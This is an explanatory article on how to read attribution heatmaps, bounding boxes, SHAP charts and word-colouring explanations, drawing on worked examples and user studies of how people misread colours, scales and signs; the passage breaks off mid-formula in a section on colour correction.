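# Reading attribution and region visualisations: what colours, boxes and highlighted areas mean

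## How scores and regions become pictures

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a table column, a word or a pixel, an attribution score that represents the part's share in the output or its effect on it. A colour photograph of only 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values, too many to read as numbers. Researchers therefore usually draw the scores as a heatmap on top of the photograph, colouring each location by its score, as the review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) describes.

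Other explanations need no scores. They draw a rectangle around a dog in a photograph, a shadow on a scan or the paragraph of a contract that supports an answer. To a viewer, a red patch and a red rectangle both mark a spot that matters. But how it matters depends on how the software produced the mark, and two marks on the same spot can be based on largely unrelated quantities.

### From a number to a colour

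An attribution map explains one output of the model, so someone has to pick that output first. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, defines a map for one chosen class at a time, based on either the raw class score or the probability that the model computes from it. A photograph of a dog beside a cat therefore has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". A part's score is positive if the part raises the chosen output and negative if it lowers it, so the dog's ears may well be positive in the "dog" map and negative in the "cat" map.

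*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) sorts recent methods for calculating the score into two families. Perturbation-based methods mask or alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. These methods can give different scores even for a model simple enough to check by hand.

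A made-up model predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros. It starts from 550, adds 10 for every square metre and 50 for a balcony, and subtracts 40 for every kilometre from the city centre. The average flat in its data has 50 square metres and is 2 kilometres from the centre, and 60% of flats have a balcony, so the average prediction is 1,000. The model predicts 1,200 for a flat of 80 square metres with a balcony, 5 kilometres from the centre.

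| Feature | Effect of one more unit | Contribution, counted from the average flat | Contribution, counted from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +10 | +300 | +800 |
| Distance from centre | −40 | −120 | −200 |
| Balcony | +50 | +20 | +50 |

A gradient-based map of this model would show the column of unit effects, with the balcony as the strongest entry, even though it contributes very little to this particular rent. The effects are also in different units, per square metre and per balcony, a problem that pixels avoid. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) makes the same criticism of gradient-based image heatmaps, which show how to change the picture to make it belong more to a class, when the reader wants to know which parts make it belong there now.

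The two columns of contributions differ only because they start from different base values. A base value is a reference output, and adding the signed contributions to it gives the prediction. Both 1,000 + 300 − 120 + 20 and 550 + 800 − 200 + 50 correctly give 1,200, but the floor area has a score of 300 in the first and 800 in the second, so readers need the base value to interpret a chart's scores. For images, the equivalent choice is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of a feature. Black images and white images are common baselines, according to *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*.

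Some methods multiply each gradient by the pixel's own value, which treats zero as the reference. This makes sense for a model that only adds up weighted inputs, but if the software codes black as 0, the product is 0 for every black pixel. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that such a map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the model correctly outputs "ball".

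The next choice is whether to keep the sign. Smilkov and colleagues saw "considerable ambiguity" here. With handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive gradient is a positive signal for the class. With ordinary photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values, which discard the sign. One possible reason is that a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, so the sign reflects the lighting more than the object. For the flat, dropping the sign would only lose information. The distance of 5 kilometres would appear as the second most important feature, but the picture wouldn't show that it lowered the rent.

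Colours need a fixed range, so the software then normalises the scores. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the two usual formulas for class activation maps, a common kind of image heatmap. With *f* for the raw score at a location, and *f*max and *f*min for the highest and lowest raw scores in the same picture, the displayed value is either

max(0, *f*) / *f*max

or

(*f* − *f*min) / (*f*max − *f*min).

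The max(0, *f*) version sets every negative score to 0. The version that subtracts *f*min sets the lowest score to 0, whatever its sign. In both, the strongest colour means only "highest in this picture", so the same deep red in two pictures may represent scores of very different sizes. A single extreme value can also squeeze all the others into a narrow band of colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that everything may then look roughly equally important. To avoid this, Smilkov and colleagues capped gradients at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, some of their maps came out almost entirely black.

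A sequential colour scale runs from little to much, for example from white to dark blue, and suits scores without a sign. A diverging scale has two hues that meet at a neutral midpoint, usually white for zero. If we divide the flat's contributions by the largest of them, floor area gets 1, distance −0.4 and the balcony 0.07. A diverging scale then shows floor area as deep red, distance as medium blue and the balcony as nearly white. If the software instead stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then applies the same blue-white-red scale, the balcony lands at 0.33. This is on the blue side of the midpoint, so the balcony looks as if it lowered the rent.

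*Visualizing Results*, a page in the manual of the attribution library Zennit, shows this effect on a test pattern that looks mostly negative although its scores run from −0.5 to 1.0. The manual recommends centring the scale on zero for signed scores, but by default Zennit stretches the scale from the lowest score to the highest and colours it blue-white-red.

The last step is the overlay, a heatmap drawn semi-transparently on top of the input. The source code of Captum, a widely used attribution library from Meta, has defaults for many of these decisions. Unless told otherwise, its image function adds up the scores of the three colour channels (so that positive and negative scores may cancel), discards the sign, caps the highest scores, divides by the cap and paints the result in blues, without a colour bar. On request, it lays the result at half opacity over a grey version of the photograph.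 If all the scores are close to zero, it still stretches them over the colour range and warns the programmer that the picture may mislead, but people who later look at the picture don't see this warning. If the user asks for signed scores, Captum paints negative ones red and positive ones green, whereas in Zennit, and in the SHAP charts common for table data, red is positive.

### Marks with an edge

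A bounding box is a rectangle defined by four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. It marks everything inside it equally and nothing outside it. A box does not need an attribution score behind it. It may come from a detector, which is a model trained to locate objects, from an annotator who drew it by hand, or from a language model that writes the coordinates as part of its answer. Coordinates written by a language model are output text like the rest of the answer, and they can mark exactly the right paragraph without being a record of what shaped the answer.

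A heatmap can also have an edge, if someone picks a threshold and keeps only the pixels above it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how this affects readers by showing 90 people heatmaps of an image classifier in one of three forms: a mask with a hard edge, a set of contour lines, or continuous colour. Each screen held nine versions of one map with different settings, and participants picked those that captured the object well. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw continuous colour accepted six of the nine versions, while a participant who saw masks accepted three. The first participant apparently tolerated a dim area between two bright halves, which the mask showed as separate pieces. Across the study, as the underlying map matched the object better, approval rose nearly twice as steeply for colour and contours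 as for masks. The experiment measured how people judge pictures, so its results don't indicate how good the classifier was.

"Matched better" needs a measure, and the standard one is intersection over union (IoU). For two regions A and B,

IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B),

the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 square pixels that share 50 cover 150 between them, so their IoU is one third. Identical regions score 1, regions that don't touch score 0, and a slip of a few pixels costs a small box more than a large one. To compute IoU for a heatmap, one first has to cut it into a region. Zhao and colleagues cut halfway between the lowest and highest value, and another threshold would have given another IoU for the same scores. The measure also can't separate a map that spills over the object from one that covers too little of it, which is why they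 recorded two further numbers: the share of the object that the map covers, and the share of the map that lies on the object.

### Four things a highlighted area can mean

A photograph of a dog might have a translucent watermark across its upper part. A classifier outputs "dog", and the visualisation shows a red patch over the watermark.

Suppose a heatmap shows red over a watermark in a photograph classified as "dog". The red may mean that changing this area would change the output. In that case the model relies on the watermark and will go wrong on photographs without one, so somebody should fix the training data. The red may instead mean that an object or finding lies there. Then a detector has correctly found a watermark, which doesn't explain how the classifier arrived at "dog". If the red is supposed to mark support for the answer, a watermark is a bad reason to believe the photograph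 shows a dog, and the reader should look at the animal before accepting the label, which may still be right. If the red only shows that some quantity inside the model is high at this location, the reader can't yet conclude anything about the output.

Pictures of a network's internal quantities are easy to mistake for maps of attribution scores because both are made in the same way. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) takes the activation of one feature inside a network, normalises it to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to the size of the photograph, colours it and adds it to the photograph. Nothing on the finished image shows that the colours represent activation rather than attribution scores.

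Attention weights are the other common case. In the models behind today's chatbots, they set how much each word or image patch draws on every other. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that models that take both images and text give high attention to some patches unrelated to the word in question. These patches show extreme activations in the same few dimensions as the marker that opens every text, which suggests that the attention comes from properties of the patches themselves. A patch that looks bright on an attention map may also contribute little, because the model multiplies each weight by a vector that holds the patch's content, and *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that these vectors are markedly small for such patches. In one example, removing them freed 0.053 of attention weight, of which 0.051 moved to similar placeholders in the instruction text.

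Highlighted words can support an answer in different ways. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) listed the claims that people may attach to highlighted words in a text and grouped the plausible ones into two behaviours. A highlight can be a summary, chosen before the decision and sufficient for reaching it, or evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision based on the whole text. A reader who wants to dispute the decision needs to know which it is, because only a summary gives grounds for saying that the unmarked words played no part.

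### Wrong scores and wrong readings

Even if a legend defines red as influence on the output "dog", the picture can still mislead. The score may misstate that influence, or the reader may take a correct score to mean something else.

A wrong score lacks faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two usual tests for highlighted words. One deletes them and checks whether the model's confidence drops. The other deletes everything else and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Faithfulness scores are indirect evidence, because both tests use incomplete text of a kind that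 may not have appeared in the model's training data, and there is no observable record of the model's reasoning to check the tests against.

An experiment using images almost exactly like the photograph above shows how far a score can go wrong. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 dogs from as many cats. In one version of the data, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Only networks trained on the first version could learn the watermark as a shortcut. They did, and their accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) once the watermark no longer went with dogs. Yet five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the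 test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance fell on that area, while its association with the class in training explained at most 3%.

The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no model. Clark and colleagues used absolute values and default settings on one small task, so signed maps might do better. Still, even a reader who understood the legend perfectly would have wrongly found fault with two sets of networks.

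A picture can mislead even when its scores are correct. The contributions to the flat's rent are exact, because the model is a sum that anyone can check, but someone who sees distance in the same blue as floor area will still conclude that living further out costs more. Faithfulness doesn't prevent this misreading, and Jacovi and Goldberg show how little it can guarantee even in text. They examined models in which one component selects words and a second component receives only those words. By the usual standard, highlighting the selected words is faithful by construction. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the decision from only the positions of those words. On news stories with four topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time. The positions may therefore carry part of the answer, while the reader attributes the decision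 to the meaning of the words. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that this doesn't prove the second component used the positions.

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide reading a heatmap into three steps: perceiving the marks, comprehending what the colours encode, and interpreting what that implies about the model. A reader can fail at any one of them. Someone with perfect eyesight who doesn't know the colour convention fails at comprehension, and someone who knows the convention but nothing about the attribution method may fail at interpretation. The researchers asked 455 people questions about heatmaps from three attribution methods, in three colour scales. Mean accuracy was 51%, while mean confidence was 73%.

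## SHAP charts: red and blue bars for table data

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is one of the most widely used attribution methods for data in tables. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017, and its software library also draws the charts. SHAP gives every feature a signed contribution counted from the average prediction, like the +300 for floor area in the rent example, and the contributions for one case always add up:

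prediction = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ (phi) is the SHAP value of one feature for this one case. If a model only adds up weighted features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value in this case and its average. In most other models, the effect of one feature depends on the others. Suppose a model adds €20,000 to the price of a house only if it has both a balcony and a sea view, and we compare such a house with one that has neither. If we add the balcony first, the price doesn't change, and adding the view then raises it by €20,000. If we add the view first, the balcony raises the price by €20,000 instead. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each feature gets a value of €10,000.

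Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Even twelve features can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so the software usually estimates the average from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

### One house, three charts

A made-up model predicts house prices in thousands of euros. It starts from 130 and adds 2 for every square metre. It subtracts 10 for every kilometre to the nearest station, 5 for every yearly burglary per 1,000 homes in the area, and 0.5 for every year of the building's age. Its prediction for the average house is 300, which is the base value. Its prediction for the house in the table is 340.

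| Feature | This house | Average house | Contribution | Bar in the waterfall plot | Segment in the force plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 150 m² | 120 m² | +60 | 280 to 340 | 280 to 340 |
| Distance to station | 5 km | 2 km | −30 | 310 to 280 | 340 to 370 |
| Burglaries | 2 | 6 | +20 | 290 to 310 | 260 to 280 |
| Age of building | 60 years | 40 years | −10 | 300 to 290 | 370 to 380 |

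A bar chart needs only the contribution column. Each bar starts at a zero line, with positive contributions running right in red and negative ones running left in blue, and the longest bar is on top. The reader can immediately see that floor area matters most and that the distance to the station lowers the predicted price by half as much as floor area raises it. To get the predicted price itself, however, the reader has to know the base value of 300 and add all the contributions to it.

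The waterfall plot has the same bars, but each starts where the previous one ended. SHAP's version begins at the bottom with the base value and the smallest contribution, so a reader moving up the chart sees the total go from 300 to 290, 310, 280 and finally 340. The order depends on the size of the contributions and is unrelated to how the model calculates.

The force plot puts everything in a single strip. The red segments lie to the left of the prediction and the blue ones to the right, as if they were pushing against each other at 340. The red segments total 80, so the strip starts at 260, and the blue ones end at 380. Neither endpoint matters. The sum starts at the base value, but this is only a mark on the axis inside the floor area segment, so a reader following the sum won't find an edge there.

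Bar lengths can only be compared within one chart, because the software fits the axis to the values it draws. A house with contributions of +6, −3, +2 and −1 could have the same picture as the one above, apart from the numbers. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports that this caused errors among people with technical backgrounds, 22 of whom worked with SHAP charts. When all the contributions were small, the bars were still long, and some participants took them for strong influences. Eight participants said that the changing scales had misled them. The paper recommends fixed scales. Normalised heatmaps have the same problem, although a bar chart at least has numbers on its axis.

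### What red and blue stand for

In the SHAP library's charts, red bars mark features that raise the model's output and blue bars mark features that lower it. Whether a higher output is good depends on what the model predicts and who is reading the chart. If the model predicts house prices, a red bar for floor area means that floor area raises the predicted price, which favours the seller over the buyer.

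Whether red or blue is good news for a loan applicant depends on what the model predicts. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) shaded the cells of a spreadsheet of loan requests by their SHAP values. The model predicted the risk of default, with a base value of 32%. One applicant had three or more dependents, which lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. That cell was blue, so blue was good news for the applicant. In the loan surveys in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), the model predicted approval, so good news was red. Some participants commented that red for positive contributions was counter-intuitive.

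Other software doesn't follow SHAP's colour convention. ELI5, another explanation library, produces a table with positive contributions in green and negative ones in red. In *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Cunha (2025) plotted SHAP values with blue for positive and red for negative, the reverse of the SHAP library's colours.

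Even within one convention, a two-class model has two correct charts for every case, and they have opposite colours. Cunha lists the SHAP values for a patient without diabetes whom a model classified correctly. They explain the output "diabetes", but the values for "no diabetes" follow from them:

| Feature | Contribution to "diabetes" | Contribution to "no diabetes" |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose of 115 | −0.043 (blue) | +0.043 (red) |
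| Two pregnancies | −0.035 (blue) | +0.035 (red) |
| Body mass index of 30.8 | +0.033 (red) | −0.033 (blue) |
| All eight features together | −0.086 | +0.086 |

The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Switching the chart to the other class therefore reverses the sign of every contribution and changes the base value from *b* to 1 − *b*. The signs also reverse between classes if the software uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because the log-odds of the two classes have opposite signs and the same size. So a red glucose bar can mean that this glucose level counts towards diabetes or against it, and the reader can tell which only from the chart's title. The word "positive" can also confuse readers, because it may refer to the sign of a contribution, to a class (here, having diabetes) or to a welcome result.

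Somebody therefore has to choose which of the two charts to show. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, investigated the rule of always presenting contributions to the outcome that the user sees as positive. Under this rule, a rejected applicant would see what counted for and against approval, even though the model predicted rejection. This suits loans, where nearly all applicants want approval. The rule is harder to apply to house prices, because buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones.

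With three or more classes, the bars for one class no longer mirror those for another. Jalali and colleagues used a model that sorted homes into low, medium and high prices. A feature that raises the probability of "low" must lower that of "medium", "high" or both, but the bars for "low" don't show which. SHAP charts can include bars for every class, but one participant complained that this meant "too many bars and numbers".

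### The beeswarm plot

A beeswarm plot covers many cases at once. Each feature has its own row, and each case appears as one dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, so a dot to the right of zero means the feature raised the output for that case. The dot's colour shows the feature's own value, from blue for low to red for high, and not the sign of the SHAP value.

In the row for burglaries, the example house is a blue dot at +20, because two burglaries is a low number. In the waterfall plot, the bar for burglaries is red, because the low number raises the price. Distance to the station has a blue bar but a reddish dot, because 5 kilometres is far, and the same is true of the building's age. Only floor area, which is high and also raises the price, is red in both charts. A reader who has just learned from a waterfall plot that red means a higher price will misread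 the other three features if they go by colour alone.

Readers can interpret a row by checking which side the red dots are on. If they are mostly on the left, as they would be for burglaries, high values tend to lower the output.

There is little experimental evidence on whether the two meanings of red confuse people. Cunha ran a small study in which 11 people with a mathematical or statistical background classified cases using a beeswarm plot, bar chart or waterfall plot. Participants had low confidence in 48% of their answers with the beeswarm plot, 36% with the bar chart and 17% with the waterfall plot. Their accuracy was 38% with the beeswarm plot, 41% with the bar chart and 25% with the waterfall plot, so people were least accurate with the chart that they were most confident using. However, none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and with three or four people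 per chart they could easily be due to chance. The study also can't isolate the effect of colour, because the beeswarm plot described the model in general while the other two charts explained the specific case that participants had to classify.

### Bar, waterfall or force plot?

There is much better evidence on the other three charts. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared them in two experiments with 546 participants in total. The experiments used a model that predicts Boston house prices from twelve features, based on data from the 1970s. The age of the data matters little because the results concern how people read the charts.

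The first experiment had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the three charts, one for each of two houses, and answered nine questions about each chart. Two questions were about importance, such as which feature contributed most to the price. Four were about direction, such as whether a feature had a positive or negative impact. Three were about adding up contributions, such as the combined effect of two features. Waterfall and force plots show explicitly how the contributions lead to the prediction, so the researchers expected participants to do better with them, particularly on the questions about adding up.

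They didn't find one. Collaris and colleagues report their main comparison as a regression in log-odds. Converted into percentages, its coefficients give a typical participant the following chances of answering correctly:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding up | 49% | 56% | 40% |

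People did slightly better at adding up with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers suspect that the effort of taking in the extra information cancelled out any benefit from it. When the charts came second in the survey, people did a little better on direction and adding up with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, so it may be more useful after some practice.

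People did clearly worse with the force plot on questions about importance, the simplest thing to read from any of these charts, and took longer to answer them. They also rated it less informative. However, its disadvantage appeared mainly when people saw it first. Those who saw it second had already worked with a bar chart or a waterfall plot, which may have taught them what to look for. The force plot was also the only chart with a horizontal layout, so the experiment can't show whether the problem is the idea of opposing forces or just the layout.

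The percentages in the table, including the low scores for direction, which the colours are supposed to show, shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how well people understand red and blue, because two of the nine questions were unusually hard. One direction question had "You cannot tell" as its correct answer, and at most 9% of participants chose it. One question about adding up asked for the *minimal* set of features that would lift the price above a certain value, and many people missed the word "minimal". If the researchers had accepted any sufficient set, 52% would have been right. Leaving out both questions didn't change the comparison between the charts.

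Participants' self-reported familiarity with charts made no substantial difference either. In the combined data from both experiments, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

For the second experiment, with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues redesigned the waterfall and force plots. They had noticed three odd choices in SHAP's designs: the waterfall plot runs from bottom to top; the force plot puts positive contributions on the left, where most charts put negative ones; and red stands for positive, while in the popular ColorBrewer scales it stands for the negative end. The redesigned waterfall plot ran from top to bottom, and the new force plot put positive contributions on the right, but neither change brought a notable improvement. Scores for importance were a little lower than in the first experiment, and scores for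 direction were a little better relative to those for importance. The force plot seemed to catch up somewhat, but not significantly.

This result suggests that reading direction makes little difference, but it doesn't show whether it matters that positive contributions are red. The paper mentions only layout changes when it describes the new charts. It reports no change of colour and doesn't compare two colour schemes with the same layout. Kaufman and colleagues didn't make that comparison either. After comments that the colours were counter-intuitive, they switched to purple and green, which also suit colour-blind readers, for a later chart, but they never tested the new colours against the old ones.

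Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively prefer bar charts, because bar charts are simpler and people read them about as well as waterfall plots. This seems reasonable for readers who see such a chart once. A waterfall plot is still useful for readers who need to know how the model got from the average to a particular prediction, which a plain bar chart doesn't show. Bar charts can also list words instead of table columns, so they could replace coloured text.

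### A contribution is not the effect of a change

Collaris and colleagues report that when participants were asked "What happens to the predicted house price if the feature X increases?", 91% expected it to rise or fall. Participants could also answer that it would stay the same or that they couldn't tell. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell, because SHAP values don't contain this information.

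In the example, the model subtracts 5 for each burglary, but burglaries have a red bar of +20 because this house has four fewer than the average, and −5 × (2 − 6) = +20. A reader who sees the red bar might wrongly infer that more burglaries would make the house more expensive. A feature's contribution can therefore have the opposite sign to the effect of increasing that feature, even in a model that only adds up weighted features.

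The size of a bar can also mislead readers about what changing a feature would do. For the flat's rent, floor area has a bar of +60, but one more square metre would add only 2. For the house with the balcony and the sea view, each feature has a bar of +€10,000, but removing the balcony would lower the prediction by the full €20,000. A SHAP value measures how much of the gap between this prediction and the average is attributed to a feature. Finding out what a change would do requires changing the value and running the model again.

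Some charts are designed to show the effect of changing a feature. A ceteris-paribus profile, one of the other displays in Kaufman and colleagues' surveys, is a line graph that shows how the output moves as one feature changes and all the others stay the same. It would show that the price falls with every burglary. The bars of LIME, an older method than SHAP, also come closer to showing the effect of a change. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case, and its bars are the weights, which Collaris and colleagues interpret as approximate rates of change. LIME and SHAP bar charts can look almost identical, so the reader has to know which method produced the bars.

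The 91% may not have misread the chart. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants instead used common sense, assuming that more crime means lower prices. In Jalali and colleagues' trial run, participants also relied on what they knew about things like crime rates and paid less attention to the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. In the burglary case, common sense would even give the right answer where the chart seems to point to the wrong one. But someone who answers this way has learned nothing about the model, which may have picked up a strange pattern from its data. Finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to look at an explanation.

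The problem extends beyond SHAP. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. For each kind, one statement was about something the explanation contained and another was about something it left open. For example, an explanation that gives an applicant the smallest change that would get a loan approved leaves open which feature matters most. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, both simple enough to explain exactly, so any mistakes came from the readers, not from inaccurate scores.

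In a study by Xuan and colleagues, people understood feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary best, but they also most often drew unsupported conclusions from these explanations. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation left the matter open. When a chart is easy to read, people may not notice what it doesn't show. The study didn't use SHAP charts, but its results fit the 91% well.

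Reading several charts may not solve this. A SHAP chart explains one case, and the same feature value may contribute differently in the next because it interacts with other features. Chromik and colleagues had 107 people study their shaded spreadsheet and rate how well they understood the model, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.75, up from 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values. The participants then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, where guessing would give 1.86. After they saw their results, the average rating dropped to 3.64, lower than before the explanations. So the SHAP values may have helped a little with the predictions, but people thought they understood the model far better than they did.

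The simplest precaution is probably to print the average value beside each feature, as in the table for the house. A label such as "2 burglaries (average 6): +20" makes it fairly obvious that the low number raises the price, though none of these studies tested such a label.

### Understanding and trust

Kaufman and colleagues studied whether people who understand a chart should trust the model more, using a model that was clearly unfair. It recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and in a test set it approved 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women. After a short tutorial, 438 people each saw seven applicants explained by one of six displays, including SHAP's waterfall and force plots. They answered questions about the model's decision, the most important feature and the direction of each influence, then rated how much they trusted the model and whether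 they thought it was fair.

| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The force plot did much better here than in the experiments of Collaris and colleagues, scoring only one point below the waterfall plot. The tutorial and the seven cases gave people time to get used to it, which fits the earlier finding that the force plot's disadvantage disappeared when people saw it second. Ceteris-paribus profiles scored low partly because the questions asked about contributions, which these profiles don't show directly.

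People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was modest (−0.28). Perceived bias explained almost all of this relationship. People who could read the chart noticed that sex affected the predictions and therefore trusted the model less, which is the right reaction to an unfair model. In a follow-up experiment, other participants saw either the unfair model or a fairer one through the same type of chart. Those who saw the fairer model trusted it more, by 0.44 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

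Another follow-up kept the unfair model and changed only the chart. One version showed extra ceteris-paribus graphs when people hovered over it, and the other was as plain as possible. People understood both about equally well, but with the extra graphs they noticed less bias and trusted the model slightly more, by 0.20 standard deviations. A designer who tests charts by asking people how much they trust the model could therefore choose a chart that makes the model's faults harder to notice.

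## Coloured words in text

Software can explain a sentence's classification by colouring its words instead of listing them in a bar chart. Each word gets a background colour, and a stronger colour means a higher score. The reader doesn't have to look back and forth between a chart and the text, but the coloured words differ in length and meaning.

Suppose a model classifies a made-up restaurant review, "Good food but disappointing service", as negative, and an attribution method scores each word by the size of its influence on the result, ignoring the sign. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the software may first have to combine several token scores into one for a long word. It then scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses each as the saturation of a red background behind the word, where 0 is white, 0.5 is pink and 1 is pure red.

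| Word | Score | Letters | Score × letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| food | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| but | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| disappointing | 0.6 | 13 | 7.8 |
| service | 0.2 | 7 | 1.4 |

"Good" and "disappointing" have the same score and therefore the same shade. But the background is as wide as the word, so if all letters have the same width, "disappointing" gets more than three times as much red. Readers should go by the shade, because those who go by the amount of red will think that "disappointing" had far more influence.

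### An experiment with random scores

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether anything besides the shade affects how people read coloured words. They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews. The colours supposedly explained a model that detects positive and negative sentiment. Participants rated one randomly chosen word per sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

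The researchers assigned the scores at random, with different scores for each participant, rather than taking them from a model. With a real model, people might rate long words higher because long words often do matter more than words like "but". Random scores have no connection to a word's length or meaning, so if people rate long words higher at the same shade, the difference must come from how they read the picture.

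The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. Word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, so "disappointing", at 13 letters, would already be past the peak. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger coloured area, but area alone can't explain the fall, and they have no full explanation for it.

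The effect of word length was also fairly small. Schuff and colleagues' statistical model places the ratings on a continuous scale, where neighbouring ratings such as 4 and 5 are about two units apart. In the published curves, word length alone moved a rating by roughly one unit at most, or half a point on the seven-point scale, while going from the palest to the deepest red moved it by more than ten units. Word length could still reverse the order of two words with similar shades.

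People also gave a word a lower rating if more of its neighbours had a stronger colour, even when its own shade was the same. Ratings were lower in longer sentences too, perhaps because a longer sentence contains a wider range of shades and people save the top ratings for a red they haven't seen yet. Some participants commented that they were comparing shades. One counted four shades of red in "Absolutely amazing job!", saw that "Absolutely" had the third darkest, and so gave it a 3.

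Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Since the scores were random, a word like "horrible" had no more influence than "table". Schuff and colleagues think people partly answered an easier question, which was what words they would use to classify the review. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences, possibly because people were cautious at first and left room for more extreme examples.

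The researchers repeated the experiment in German, with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a supposed fact-checking model. Shade, word length, sentence length and the number of sentences already seen all affected the ratings again. But the effect of word length levelled off at about 15 letters instead of reversing after eight, perhaps because German words are longer. A word's rank among the shades in its sentence had no detectable effect. The German analysis didn't include sentiment, so it can't confirm the earlier finding about it.

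It did find effects of capital letters, position in the sentence and grammatical role, none of which had been significant in English. Numbers and time expressions such as "today" got particularly high ratings. These matter when checking a fact, so here too people may have rated what they themselves would look at.

### Pale colours and readers' own opinions

Schuff and colleagues also conclude from participants' comments that people seem to treat "very pale" and "no colour" as different categories, although the scores run continuously down to zero. One participant gave the full stop in "Would do business with them again." a 1 because it had no colour at all. Another thought that the model probably hadn't even noticed a person's last name. In the restaurant review, "food" has a score of 0.1, and on many screens its background would look white. A reader might conclude that the word had no influence,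 when it had a small one.

Other participants trusted their own judgement over the colours. In "Room was amazing.", the full stop was red, but one person gave it only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. A German participant complained that the colours gave "thunderstorms" far too little weight and "year" too much. That would be a reasonable criticism of a model, but the question was how important the word had been *to the model*, and a model may well rely on punctuation. As with the house-price charts, readers who go by common sense may miss such patterns.

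### Colour correction and bars

Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies in another experiment, with 60 new participants and 9,000 ratings. This time the scores came from applying integrated gradients to a real sentiment model. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word.

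The correction uses the statistical model from the first English experiment to predict how important a word will seem to people. Let *u*(*s*, *x*) be this prediction for a word with score *s* and properties *x*, such as its length, its sentiment and the length of its sentence. The predicted bias is

*b* = *u*(*s*, *x*) − *u*(*s*₀, *x*ref),

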